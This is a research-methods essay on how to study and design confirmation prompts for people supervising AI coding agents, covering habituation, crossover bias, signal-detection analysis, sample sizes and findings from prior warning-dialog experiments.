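When each participant tries two conditions, researchers usually control for learning by having half the participants do the conditions in one order and half in the other. This is called counterbalancing, and the design is called a crossover. To test whether confirmation prompts help, for instance, one group could start with prompts and the other without them, and then they would switch. Each condition comes second equally often, so a gain that everyone makes in the second block should cancel out.

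The gain cancels out if it is the same for both groups. Greenwald (1976) warned in *Within-Subjects Designs*, a classic paper on when to give each person more than one treatment, that it may not be. One example is a reaction-time test after each of several drugs. If traces of one drug last longer than those of another, they disturb the next test more, and reversing the order doesn't remove the disturbance. Psychologists call this unequal carry-over differential or asymmetric transfer.

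Confirmation prompts could easily make the carryover between blocks depend on which block comes first. A person who has to answer prompts in the first block looks at more individual actions than a person who starts without prompts, and so learns more about what the agent's errors look like. They keep that knowledge when the prompts go away.

Suppose prompts raise the log-odds of detection by 0.5. Suppose also that people gain 1.0 in the second block if their first block had prompts, but 0.4 if it didn't. The table gives each group's log-odds relative to a beginner without prompts.

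| | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts, then no prompts** | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **No prompts, then prompts** | 0 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |

In the first block, the group with prompts is ahead by 0.5, which is the true benefit. In the second block, the group with prompts is behind by 0.1, because the other group is still using what the prompts taught it. The crossover estimate averages the two comparisons:

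(0.5 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

More than half of the benefit has disappeared, even though the experiment was properly counterbalanced and had no measurement errors. Recruiting more people would only make the researchers more certain of 0.2.

*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the general rule that the pooled estimate equals the true effect plus half the carry-over gap, which is the average carry-over after the control condition minus the average after the treatment. In the example, the gap is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so the estimate is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If people gained 0.7 in the second block regardless of which condition came first, the gap would be zero and the estimate would equal the true effect of 0.5. Carry-over therefore biases this estimate only when its average differs between the two orders.

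#### When habituation is what carries over

Habituation can bias a crossover in the same way. For example, an experiment might compare uniform and selective friction when selective friction is truly better by 0.5. Everyone gains 0.7 from practice, but a block of uniform prompts habituates people enough that they lose 0.6 in the next block, while they lose only 0.2 after a block of selective prompts.

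People who start with uniform friction then carry a net gain of 0.1 into the second block, and people who start with selective friction carry 0.5. The difference is −0.4, so the experiment shows an advantage of 0.3 for selective friction instead of 0.5. The worse a design is at holding people's attention, the more it lowers performance in the next block, which tests the other design. A crossover is therefore likely to underrate a prompt whose main advantage is that people habituate to it less.

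#### How likely is this in practice?

Researchers often test for unequal carry-over and rely on the crossover estimate if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang show that this test is usually too weak to justify doing so. They took data from 453 people who had answered a survey question about government spending in two wordings, and simulated unequal carry-over by subtracting 0.20 points on a three-point scale from one group's second answers. The test did not detect it. With that many people, comparing only the first answers would detect a 0.20-point difference between the wordings 80% of the time, but the carry-over gap would have to be 0.34 points for the test to detect it as often.

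Most published crossovers are probably less distorted than the worked example. Liu and Zhang estimated that the gap, in either direction, averaged about 35% of the reported effect in eight papers with statistically significant results, compared with three times the reported effect in the example. An unfavourable gap of 35% would turn a true benefit of 0.5 into about 0.43. But these were mostly survey experiments, and people learn very little from one survey question about how to answer the next. They probably learn more from reviewing an agent's commands.

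#### Noticing the comparison

Greenwald describes another problem that fits the suspicious programmer. People who experience two conditions notice the difference between them and may start to guess what the researchers want. If the lighting in a workroom keeps changing, workers may respond to their theory about the changes as well as to the light. Greenwald calls this sensitization, which is unrelated to the sensitisation in the dual-process theory of habituation. A participant whose prompts vanish halfway through a session will probably realise that the study is about prompts, and may check unusually carefully from then on.

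For reasons like these, the psychologist E. C. Poulton argued in 1973 that researchers should usually avoid giving the same person several treatments, or should at least back up the results with separate groups. Greenwald thought this went too far. He argued that when a person gets only one treatment, that treatment becomes the context, and that the experiment should resemble the situation researchers want to learn about.

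On that view, the right comparison depends on how developers work. A developer who switches between Manual mode and auto mode several times a day carries habits from one to the other, and a crossover study imitates that fairly well. A developer who has answered the same prompt in Manual mode for six months has no habits from another mode to carry over, so a group that sees only that prompt would represent them better.

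## What kind of study could separate habituation from learning?

Researchers can avoid carry-over between conditions by keeping each person in one condition. They still need several groups, because a single group's scores reflect the combined effects of habituation, practice, fatigue and suspicion. The study below is hypothetical and uses round numbers.

Each participant supervises a simulated coding agent through three blocks of 200 actions. Ten actions in each block are seeded errors. Every action appears for ten seconds before it runs, next to a "Reject" button. A confirmation prompt adds a box that holds the action until the person answers. The button lets people who get no prompts reject actions too, so that they also have a hit rate to compare.

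### Four arms

The researchers assign people at random to four groups, usually called arms:

| Arm | Prompts per block | Wrong actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| **No prompts** | 0 | None |
| **Uniform** | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| **Selective** | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| **Random** | 20 | 1 on average (5%) |

In the selective arm, prompts appear on 20 actions that a signal marks as risky, while the random arm has the same number of prompts on actions chosen at random.

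Comparing the uniform arm with the no-prompt arm shows how much prompts help and whether the help fades. Suppose that in the first block, people with prompts catch 15 more of every 100 errors than people without them, but in the third block only 5 more. Both groups have worked on the same kind of actions for about as long, so ordinary practice and fatigue should explain little of that drop. This assumes that both groups learn equally, which they may not. If prompts make people study more commands, people in the uniform arm learn more, and their extra skill hides some of the habituation.

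The uniform and random arms differ in how many prompts people see. In both, a prompted action has the same 5% chance of being wrong, so a steeper decline in the uniform arm suggests that repetition caused it. But a person who estimates the agent's error rate from the actions they check will learn it faster with 200 prompts than with 20, and might then stop checking sooner without having habituated. To prevent this, the researchers can tell everyone beforehand that about one action in 20 is wrong.

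The random and selective arms get the same number of prompts, so a difference between them comes from where the prompts appear. Equal learning is least plausible in this comparison, because people in the selective arm are prompted on seven of the ten errors in each block, and people in the random arm on about one. People in the selective arm may also learn that actions without a prompt are probably fine, and stop checking them. Three of the ten errors are among those unprompted actions, so the researchers have to score all 200 actions.

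A designer can compare uniform with selective prompts to find out which works better, but the comparison doesn't show why, because the arms differ in both the number of prompts and the information the prompts carry.

After the last block, the researchers can check whether the arms learned equally. Every participant judges a new list of commands, half of them wrong, with no prompt box, no time limit and a payment for each right answer. If the arms score about the same, unequal learning probably doesn't explain the main result. If the uniform arm scores higher, the main result probably understates habituation. Low scores are harder to interpret because they could also come from tiredness.

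### Training and planted errors

Participants train before the measured blocks, so that most of their learning is over when the blocks start. They practise on a plain list of commands, with feedback, so that they don't begin habituating to the prompt box. In the last part of the training, 5% of the commands should contain errors, as in the measured blocks.

Researchers can give everyone the same amount of training, long enough for average scores to level off in a pilot study, and assign people to arms afterwards. This is safer than training each person until they catch, say, 80% of errors. Someone who catches 70% on average has about a one in four chance of catching at least 16 out of 20. Their score will then tend to fall back to 70%, which looks like habituation if the researchers use the training score as the baseline.

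Participants get no feedback between blocks, because Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers results halfway through their study, which made at least one programmer suspect traps. They also repeated the order of the tasks, so an alert participant could have worked out which task contained the defect. Placing the seeded errors at random positions prevents this.

The study should also randomize which actions are wrong. The researchers can write a correct and a wrong version of each command, for example one that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes the source code, then randomly assign which version each person sees and in which block. Otherwise, the errors in the third block could be harder to spot than those in the first.

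Two of the ten errors in each block should be so blatant that anyone who reads the command will reject it. These errors help show whether people have stopped reading or have become worse at judging what they read. Two errors are too few to assess one person, but an arm of 100 people provides 200 responses to them per block, enough to estimate the share of blatant errors rejected to within about seven percentage points.

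Asking people how confident they are would not replace planted errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the silent defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 for tasks where they caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. Eye tracking did not reliably indicate whether people had fixed a defect. Across all the tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect, but the pattern reversed among people who fixed one defect and missed the other.

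### Diagnostic tests at the end

A steeper decline in the uniform arm could still have causes other than habituation. To narrow them down, the researchers add a fourth block and randomly divide the uniform arm into four subgroups. One continues as before, and the other three each get one change: a prompt that looks different, a rest, or higher stakes. Nobody gets more than one change, because a rest could alter how people respond to a new design.

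#### A new appearance

The new prompt has different colours and layout, but the same words and the same buttons in the same places. If the subgroup that sees it catches more errors than the subgroup that keeps the old prompt, habituation to the old prompt is a likely reason. Fatigue would not explain the recovery. Participants might take the new look as a warning, so the researchers should announce beforehand that the change is only cosmetic.

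A new design could disrupt both habituation and a practised click, so this test does not clearly separate them. Another subgroup could see the old box with "Yes" and "No" swapped, which would interfere with the click but leave the box looking familiar.

The no-prompt arm can also help if it receives its first prompts in the fourth block. By then, these people have worked for about as long as the uniform arm, but the prompts are new to them. If they catch many more errors than people who have already answered 600 prompts, the earlier prompts probably caused the difference, provided the two arms learned equally.

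#### A rest

Rest can reverse both fatigue and habituation, so the researchers should split this subgroup again. Half the people rest, while the other half spend the same time on other tiring work, such as proofreading. Both halves get a break from the prompt, but only the first gets a break from effort. Recovery in both halves would point to habituation, while recovery only in the half that rested would point to fatigue.

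The break may have to be long. In the five-day brain-scanning experiment, people regained only about half of the day's decline in attention overnight, so a study with a 15-minute break could find no recovery even if people had habituated.

#### Higher stakes

Participants need a reason to check from the start, and the cost-benefit rule gives a rough minimum penalty for a missed error. If 5% of actions are wrong, the earlier 20-second check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile only if the penalty is worth at least 20 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 500 seconds of the participant's time. At $15 an hour, that is about $2.10. The researchers could deduct $3 for each missed error in the main blocks and $15 in the test.

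If detection jumps as soon as the penalty rises, people were still able to spot the errors but had decided that checking wasn't worth $3. The jump could also come from the announcement itself, which interrupts the routine. The subgroup that continues as before should therefore get an equally prominent message that changes nothing.

Interviews suggest that people respond to stakes in their ordinary work. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their experiment, and one said he would not directly use its output for a high-value task. Another knew that he checked too little and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't been paying attention. Higher stakes should help the first two users more than those who don't notice their lapses.

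### The analysis

The researchers want to know whether d' falls more in one arm than in another. They can answer this with a probit mixed model, which predicts each rejection from the action, the block and the arm. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, use this kind of model to study how well people tell lies from truths. For the uniform and random arms, it looks like this:

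z(P) = b₀ + b₁E + b₂B + b₃A + b₄EB + b₅EA + b₆BA + b₇EBA + person + item

P is the chance that the person rejects the action, and z is the same function as in the formula for d'. E is +½ for a wrong action and −½ for a correct one. B is 0 in the first block and 1 in the last. A is 0 in the random arm and 1 in the uniform arm.

In the first block of the random arm, B and A are both 0. For an average person and item, z(P) is then b₀ + b₁/2 for a wrong action and b₀ − b₁/2 for a correct one. The difference between these values is z(H) − z(F), so b₁, the coefficient on error, is d'. Their average is b₀, which is −c.

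The products of E, B and A are interactions, which show how one influence depends on another. Here is an invented result:

| | d' in the first block | d' in the last block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random prompts** | 2.1 | 2.3 | +0.2 |
| **Uniform prompts** | 2.1 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

The coefficient on error × block × arm, b₇, is the test of habituation's effect on sensitivity. It equals the difference between these changes, which is −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. The uniform arm's loss of 0.5 alone would understate the effect, because the random arm improved by 0.2. The coefficient on block × arm, b₆, is the corresponding difference for the threshold. If it is negative, people in the uniform arm became more willing to approve, relative to the random arm.

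Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, applies the same reasoning to speed daters who judge whether a partner is interested. A difference in sensitivity between groups of daters appears as an interaction between group and the partner's real interest.

#### Why people and items need their own terms

The person term lets people differ in their threshold, their d' and how much each changes between blocks. Without it, the model treats 600 answers from one person as if they came from 600 people, which makes the results look too certain. Dissanayake and colleagues compared defects that came directly after an obvious mistake with those that came later. The p-value was 0.023 when they treated tasks as independent, but 0.046 when they accounted for several tasks coming from the same person.

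Pooling everyone's answers can also make sensitivity appear to fall when no individual's has. Suppose two people both have a d' of 2 and a threshold (c) of 0 in the first block. In the last block, one has become suspicious (c = −1) and the other lax (c = 1), but each still has a d' of 2. Their pooled hit rate is 74% and their pooled false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d' of only 1.28.

The item term accounts for some commands looking alarming whether or not they are wrong. It matters most when a study uses few commands, because one strange command can distort the result.

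Models with this many terms sometimes fail to fit. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of brain activity and perception, left out person-specific effects that caused this problem. Samara recommends trying other adjustments before dropping any person-specific effects that matter to the theory. That seems wiser here, because ignoring differences in how people habituate would make the estimate of b₇ look more certain than it is.

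#### What b₇ cannot show

A negative b₇ could mean that people lost skill or that they left prompts unread, since both lower measured d'. The blatant errors and the final list of commands help distinguish the two. If people miss many blatant errors at the prompts but do well on the list, they can still recognise errors but have mostly stopped reading the prompts.

If people rate how sure they are of each answer on the final list, their ratings can also test the assumption that impressions of wrong and correct actions have the same spread. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* extends the probit model to ratings, with 200 participants who judged words on a three-level scale. Asking for ratings at every prompt, rather than only on the final list, would make people stop and think, which could undo the habituation under study.

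The researchers should report the number of missed errors as well as the coefficients. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, warned in 2017 that an interaction in a probit model can have the opposite sign from its effect on the outcome. A simple change between blocks can mislead in the same way. If d' rises from 2.12 to 2.30 while c rises from 0.22 to 1.40, sensitivity improves, but the hit rate falls from 80% to 40% and people miss three times as many errors.

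### How many errors and how many people?

Forty actions with 5% errors contain two errors, so a person's hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Take someone who really catches 80% of errors and rejects 4 of the 38 correct actions. With the usual correction for zeros, their d' comes out as follows:

| Errors caught | Chance of this result | Measured d' |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 4% | 0.23 |
| 1 of 2 | 32% | 1.20 |
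| 2 of 2 | 64% | 2.17 |

A single unlucky miss could make this person's d' fall from 2.17 to 1.20 between blocks. Measuring d' to within about 0.6 either way would take roughly 24 errors, or nearly 490 actions, in each block.

The mixed model combines information across people, so it doesn't require a reliable d' for each person. A hundred people with two errors each supply 200 errors. The estimates can still be uncertain, however. Zloteanu and Vuorre's example used artificial data that imitated a real experiment, with 106 people who each judged 40 statements, half of them lies. The 95% interval for average d' ran from −0.35 to 0.38, partly because people differed so much.

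#### One error per person

In Anthropic's experiment, which planted one error per person, the hit rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% late. A new study that wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, with a two-sided 5% test, needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 103

people in each group, or 206 in total. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

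That comparison only shows that late errors get through more often. To show that uniform prompts are responsible, the study also needs early and late groups with random prompts. If the hit rate under random prompts stays at 17%, the same calculation gives 257 people in each of the four groups, or 1,028 in total. If it falls half as much as under uniform prompts, to 11%, the study needs about 3,700 people in total.

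Data Colada's general rule is that if 100 people are enough to show an effect, it takes at least 400 to show that another condition removes it. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect in the same study. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes 16 times the sample. But if the effect appears in only one of two equal groups, the interaction is twice as large as the average effect, and detecting either takes the same sample size.

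#### Many errors per person

Measuring each person in several blocks requires far fewer participants, because people serve as their own baseline. *How many participants do I need to test an interaction* (Sommet, Weissman and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which a mixed design, which combines comparisons within and between people, raised power by 75%. One-sided tests raised it by 21%, but they would be risky here. People might learn enough from uniform prompts to improve their d' relative to the random arm, and a one-sided test for a loss could not detect that improvement.

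The table gives the estimated number of people each arm needs to detect an extra fall in d' of 0.3 under uniform prompts. For someone with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, that fall means missing about five more of every 100 errors and rejecting about three more of every 100 correct actions. The calculation assumes that the true change in d' varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.4. As before, it uses an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a two-sided 5% test.

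| Actions per block | Wrong actions | Time per block at ten seconds each | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 (5%) | 7 minutes | About 410 |
| 40 | 10 (25%) | 7 minutes | About 135 |
| 200 | 10 (5%) | 33 minutes | About 105 |
| 400 | 20 (5%) | 67 minutes | About 65 |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 2 hours 47 minutes | About 100 |

With 200 actions per block, the four arms need about 420 people. The diagnostic tests raise the total to about 735, because each subgroup of the uniform arm should have about 105 people to detect a recovery of 0.3. Splitting the rest group or adding a group with swapped buttons would require more people.

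These figures are rough. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions* describes a better way to plan, by generating many artificial datasets, fitting the model to each and counting how often the result is significant. Samara considers such simulations essential when the two kinds of item are not equally common, as with wrong and correct actions here.

### Planting more errors makes the task less realistic

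The easiest way to reduce the number of participants needed is to plant more errors. With 40 actions per block, raising the share of actions that contain errors from 5% to 25% cuts the number of people needed per arm from about 410 to 135. Dissanayake and colleagues used a much higher share, with defects in four of their six tasks.

But frequent errors change how people behave. Under the earlier formula for the best threshold, a person with a d' of 2.12 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should reject 37% of wrong actions when 5% of all actions are wrong, but 71% when 25% are. So the study would make people seem much better at catching errors than they are at work. In theory d' stays the same, so a high error rate might still suit a test of sensitivity.

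The larger problem is that frequent errors could prevent the decline the study is meant to detect. If one action in four is wrong, people get less practice at answering "Yes" and have a much better reason to keep reading the prompts. Finding no habituation under those conditions would be weak evidence that people don't habituate to prompts from an agent that gets 1% of its actions wrong.

Researchers could test this by running the uniform and random arms at two error rates. If uniform prompts lowered d' by 0.3 when errors were rare and not at all when they were common, detecting that difference would take about 840 people instead of 210. They could also keep errors at 1% and use blocks of nearly three hours, probably spread over several days. Attention could then recover between sessions, as it does for a developer who goes home at night, but the study could miss a decline that builds up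 over one long afternoon.

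## Does prompting less often, or differently, keep people checking?

A designer who can't wait for such a study can either prompt less often or keep prompting for every action but change the prompt. Changing only the appearance helped in the app store experiment, though students who saw polymorphic warnings still became less careful. Some researchers have gone further by disabling the "Yes" button until the person has waited or done something with the text.

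### Making people handle the text

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people online to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "Yes" button worked, and a status line in the box showed how many they had answered, which they didn't need to know. After two and a half minutes, the status line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish the study early, and the "No" button started working. The researchers counted how many people pressed it at the first opportunity.

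In all, 872 people finished the experiment. Some saw a plain box, and others saw one of these changes:

| What the box did | Pressed "No" at the first opportunity |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14% |
| Showed the status line in yellow on black | 15% |
| Moved a highlight to the line and disabled "Yes" for five seconds | 59% |
| Moved a highlight to the line, then faded the text in letter by letter | 56% |
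| Made the person sweep the mouse across the text | 58% |
| Moved a highlight to the line, then required the sweep | 43% |
| Made the person retype the text | 73% |

Two more groups, one with the plain box and one with the yellow text, got the new instruction after only 22 boxes. They scored 13% and 19%, so the extra repetitions in the longer version made little difference, and most of the decline had apparently happened by the 22nd box. About six in ten people without a forced delay or action never pressed "No", even though the instruction switched to capital letters halfway through the test.

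The most surprising result came from the retyping group, who had to type out an instruction to press "No" before they could press "Yes". About a quarter of them typed it and then pressed "Yes" anyway. One participant in the experiment said they had carried on because the task was fun, so a few may have had a reason, but the rest seem to have responded automatically.

This experiment couldn't measure a false-alarm rate, because "No" didn't work while it was the wrong answer. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also point out that people annoyed by the delays may have been keener to try "No" once "Yes" stopped working immediately, which would exaggerate the benefit.

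#### Better judgment or more refusals?

Two other experiments in the same paper do report both rates. In one, people thought they were reviewing online games. One game's website asked to install software, published either by Microsoft or by "Miicr0s0ft". Each person saw only one box.

| | Refused "Miicr0s0ft" | Refused Microsoft | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain box** | 39% | 37% | 0.07 |
| **Yellow on black** | 61% | 35% | 0.64 |
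| **Highlight and five-second delay** | 69% | 40% | 0.73 |
| **Retyping** | 68% | 40% | 0.70 |

With the plain box, people could hardly tell the two publishers apart. The other designs raised the refusal rate much more for the fake publisher than for the real one, so they helped people distinguish the two rather than just making them refuse more often. Some people who refused the software from Microsoft, the real publisher, may not have wanted it, so those refusals may not all be mistakes.

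Yellow text worked nearly as well as a forced delay when people first saw it. In the other experiment, after many repetitions, it worked no better than the plain box. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but a designer who tests prompts only on newcomers could easily choose the wrong one.

#### Does the benefit last?

The 2013 experiment tested everyone after heavy repetition, so it couldn't show whether forcing people to act prevents a decline or only raises the starting point. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups who saw the box only a few times before the change. When the box had no special design, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third as repetition increased, but it did not fall with the two designs that made people interact with the text.

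In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) then repeated the experiment with the plain box and the mouse sweep. The percentages below come from the counts they give for both studies.

| | After 1 box | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain, 2014** | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| **Sweep, 2014** | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| **Plain, replication** | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| **Sweep, replication** | 55% | 44% | 37% |

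In the replication, people who had to sweep the mouse noticed the change far more often than people who didn't, but they also became less likely to notice it as the box repeated. Their log-odds of noticing fell by about 0.7 between the first and last columns, nearly as much as the 0.8 drop with the plain box. Each percentage comes from about 100 people and could be off by around ten points, so the two studies may disagree partly by chance. Sweeping clearly raises detection, but it is much less certain that it reduces habituation.

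Busse and colleagues also ran a new version with 1,236 people. Participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". In two of the three payment groups, each correct acceptance earned 2.5 or 10 cents, up to 50 cents, and accepting an "Unknown" message forfeited the whole bonus. The bonus reduced the share of choices that broke the rules by 12 to 14 percentage points, so people evidently could check more carefully when paid to.

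With the plain box, people who had seen 20 boxes before the test broke the rules 16 points more often than those who had seen one. With the sweep, the difference was about one point, which fits the original study better than the replication. But the researchers also made "Unknown" messages much rarer for the people who had seen 20 boxes. The 16-point difference therefore combines the effects of repetition and rarity, and the sweep may have protected people against either.

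#### The cost of a sweep

In the 2013 study, people took a median of 37 seconds over their first sweep and less than five after practice. Sweeping still added three to four seconds per box, so a developer who answers 200 prompts a day would spend 10 to 13 minutes sweeping.

The designer also has to know which part of the prompt matters. A coding agent could make the developer retype a folder's name before deleting it. But retyping `npm test` wouldn't help the developer notice a dangerous script that the prompt doesn't show.

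### Making people wait

A delay is easier to add, because the designer doesn't have to pick out the important text. People entering data are bad at spotting their own typing errors, even when told to check. In their laboratory study *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) briefly locked people out before they could confirm what they had typed. The lockouts made people more likely to check, and longer lockouts had a larger effect.

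They then ran a second experiment online, where longer lockouts led people to switch to other tasks. This makes sense, since people at home have other browser tabs, while people in a laboratory have little to do except look at the screen. A developer waiting for a button is more like someone at home. They might read the command during a delay of a second or two, but with a 20-second delay they might check their email and come back once the button works, still without having read the command.

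A longer delay can also make people refuse more without judging better. In the remaining experiment from *Your Attention Please*, a game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared delays of five and ten seconds, both combined with the moving highlight:

| | Refused access to all files | Refused a cookie | d' |
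|---|---|---|---|
| **Five seconds** | 73% | 64% | 0.26 |
| **Ten seconds** | 81% | 76% | 0.16 |

Each percentage comes from about 35 people, so the difference in d' could be due to chance. But there is no sign that the extra five seconds helped people tell the requests apart. Some people probably gave up on the game because it wasn't worth the wait.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six forms of friction on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One hid the chatbot's answer and showed it for 15 seconds at a time. Another made people hold down four keys at once to see it, and a third made them draft their own answer first. Chen and Gero had dropped long delays while designing the study because these seemed disproportionate in a quick exchange with a chatbot.

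All six increased the time people took, their workload and their sense that the writing was their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. Chen and Gero found that friction could keep people involved when it directed their effort to the content, but got in the way when people had to concentrate on operating the interface. They didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors, but their distinction is still a sensible test for a confirmation prompt. By that test, typing the folder's name is better than holding down four keys because it directs effort to the command.

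### Prompting only for risky actions

Few developers would put up with retyping part of every command. Selective friction would require this only for the actions most likely to be wrong. A signal called the trigger determines which actions get a prompt, so if it misses an error, nobody gets a chance to reject that action.

A small example shows how good the trigger has to be. Suppose that an agent takes 100 actions and two are wrong, one in each half. Assume that people catch 17% of errors in the first half and 5% in the second, as Anthropic's testers did early and late in a session. Uniform prompts then catch, on average,

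0.17 + 0.05 = 0.22 errors

Now suppose that a trigger flags 80% of wrong actions, and that prompts are rare enough for people to keep catching 17% of the errors they see. Selective prompts catch

2 × 0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 0.27 errors

More generally, if the trigger flags a share *f* of the wrong actions, selective prompts catch 0.34*f* errors. They catch more than uniform prompts only if *f* is above 0.22/0.34, or about 65%.

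These catch rates are assumptions, and nobody knows whether the catch rate would stay at 17% with selective prompts. Even in this example, prompting less often achieves little by itself. It catches 0.05 more errors per 100 actions, or about one more in every 1,900 actions, and both designs let through more than 85% of errors.

#### Longer sessions and better prompts

The result changes with the length of the session. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and people's catch rate drops from 17% to 5% after 50 prompts. With uniform prompts, the drop comes after only one error on average, so people catch 0.17 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.12 errors. A trigger that flags 100 actions doesn't prevent the drop, but delays it until halfway through the session. If the trigger flags 80% of the wrong actions (*f* = 80%), people catch 0.80 × (10 × 0.17 + 10 × 0.05) = 1.76 errors. To break even, it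 now has to flag only about 51% of them.

A designer can gain more by using the saved time to improve the remaining prompts. Ten prompts at 39 seconds each take about as long as 100 at four seconds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took 39 seconds to decide when they were shown the user's instructions and a log of the agent's actions. They rejected about one and a half times as many malicious requests as with a plain prompt. If the same ratio applied here, people would catch about 26% of flagged errors instead of 17%.

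| | Uniform prompts catch | Selective prompts catch (*f* = 80%) | Share the trigger must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 actions, 2 wrong** | 0.22 | 0.27 | 65% |
| **1,000 actions, 20 wrong** | 1.12 | 1.76 | 51% |
| **100 actions, more evidence in each prompt** | 0.22 | 0.42 | 42% |

Yan's experiment is less encouraging, because people blocked no more overreach when an unusually good trigger limited the prompts than when they were prompted for every action. The session was short, so people may not have had time to become less attentive to uniform prompts, which would have left little decline for selective prompts to prevent.

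#### Where the trigger comes from

One possible trigger is the model's uncertainty. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine this for decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. In their version of selective friction, the decision-maker always sees the model's prediction, with a yellow flag if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They argue that under UK law this is preferable to withholding uncertain predictions, but they are unsure whether the flags improve decisions.

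They also note that a model can be accurate overall but poorly calibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often it is right. For a coding agent, the dangerous case is deleting the wrong folder with high confidence. An uncertainty trigger wouldn't flag this, however carefully the designer set the threshold. A trigger based on possible damage would flag the deletion regardless of the model's confidence, but it would also flag many correct deletions.

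### Does a missing prompt look like a sign of safety?

Selective prompts could also make people less careful about actions that don't trigger one. If a developer learns that risky commands trigger a prompt, they may assume that a command without one is safe.

In the example with 100 actions, even a small effect of this kind would cancel the benefit of selective prompting. With uniform prompts, an average of 1.78 errors get through. Suppose a developer who sees every prompt also watches the agent work and notices 3% of those errors in time, while a developer with selective prompts relies on the trigger and notices none. The first developer catches about 0.05 more errors this way, which equals the entire advantage of selective prompting.

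The experiment by Collins and colleagues gives some evidence against this worry. Of the 100 participants, 53 had an extra button that appeared only on topics where the person had outscored the language model, and the rest had only the ordinary button. None of the 53 saw the extra button on biology questions, so they might have concluded that the model was especially trustworthy there.

Instead, they asked for the model's prediction less often on all four topics, including biology, than people with the ordinary button. Their accuracy did not change significantly. They estimated the model's accuracy to be lower across all topics and tended to be more confident in their own answers.

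The wording may explain this better than the friction does. People read on the extra button that the model had done worse than they had, and they may have applied that message to biology too. Confirmation prompts don't usually include a warning that the agent is unreliable. Collins and colleagues measured requests for help, and a person who asks for less help isn't necessarily better at finding mistakes in it.

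Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found something closer to the feared effect. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a heatmap that coloured uncertain words red. Everyone could search the web or open links to check an answer.

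People who saw scores for the reasoning steps checked outside sources less, apparently relying on the scores instead. They did not agree with the model more often, but they were less confident in their own answers. People who saw the coloured words agreed with the model more. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

Like a missing prompt, a low uncertainty score can lead people to think they needn't look further. But the scores were visible on every answer, whereas a developer may not notice that a prompt didn't appear. Yan's participants who wrote their own permission rules may have been falsely reassured in a similar way. The objection is plausible and has some support, but these experiments don't test it directly.

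### Scheduling checks to save time

A system can stop at regular points instead of at risky actions, and let the user inspect everything it has done since the last stop. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) designed a model that places these stops to minimise the expected time for the whole task.

They began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip. People typically checked the result, looked back through the steps for any error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that even though they could take over at any time, they were unsure when to look, which is a problem for the developers who let an agent run and plan to interrupt it.

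A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each of which takes 20 seconds and has a 3% chance of going wrong. A check takes 20 seconds and always finds the first error. The agent then redoes everything from that point correctly.

| | Checking | Redoing | Total extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check after every step** | 600 seconds | 18 seconds | 618 seconds |
| **Check after every ten steps** | 60 seconds | 91 seconds | 151 seconds |
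| **Check only at the end** | 20 seconds | 213 seconds | 233 seconds |

Frequent checks waste time when most steps are fine, and a single check at the end makes the agent redo too much.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents in two ways, with the scheduled stops and with a single check at the end. Of these, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled stops, and the average time to finish a task was 13.54% lower with them.

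The experiment compared scheduled stops with one check at the end, so the stops added prompts, although people often cite results like this in favour of fewer prompts. It didn't test whether scheduled stops work better than confirming every step. Saved time also doesn't mean better detection, because people can finish faster either by finding the same errors sooner or by looking less carefully. The calculation above assumes that every check succeeds. If people miss most errors at a stop, the agent builds on those errors and the expected saving disappears.

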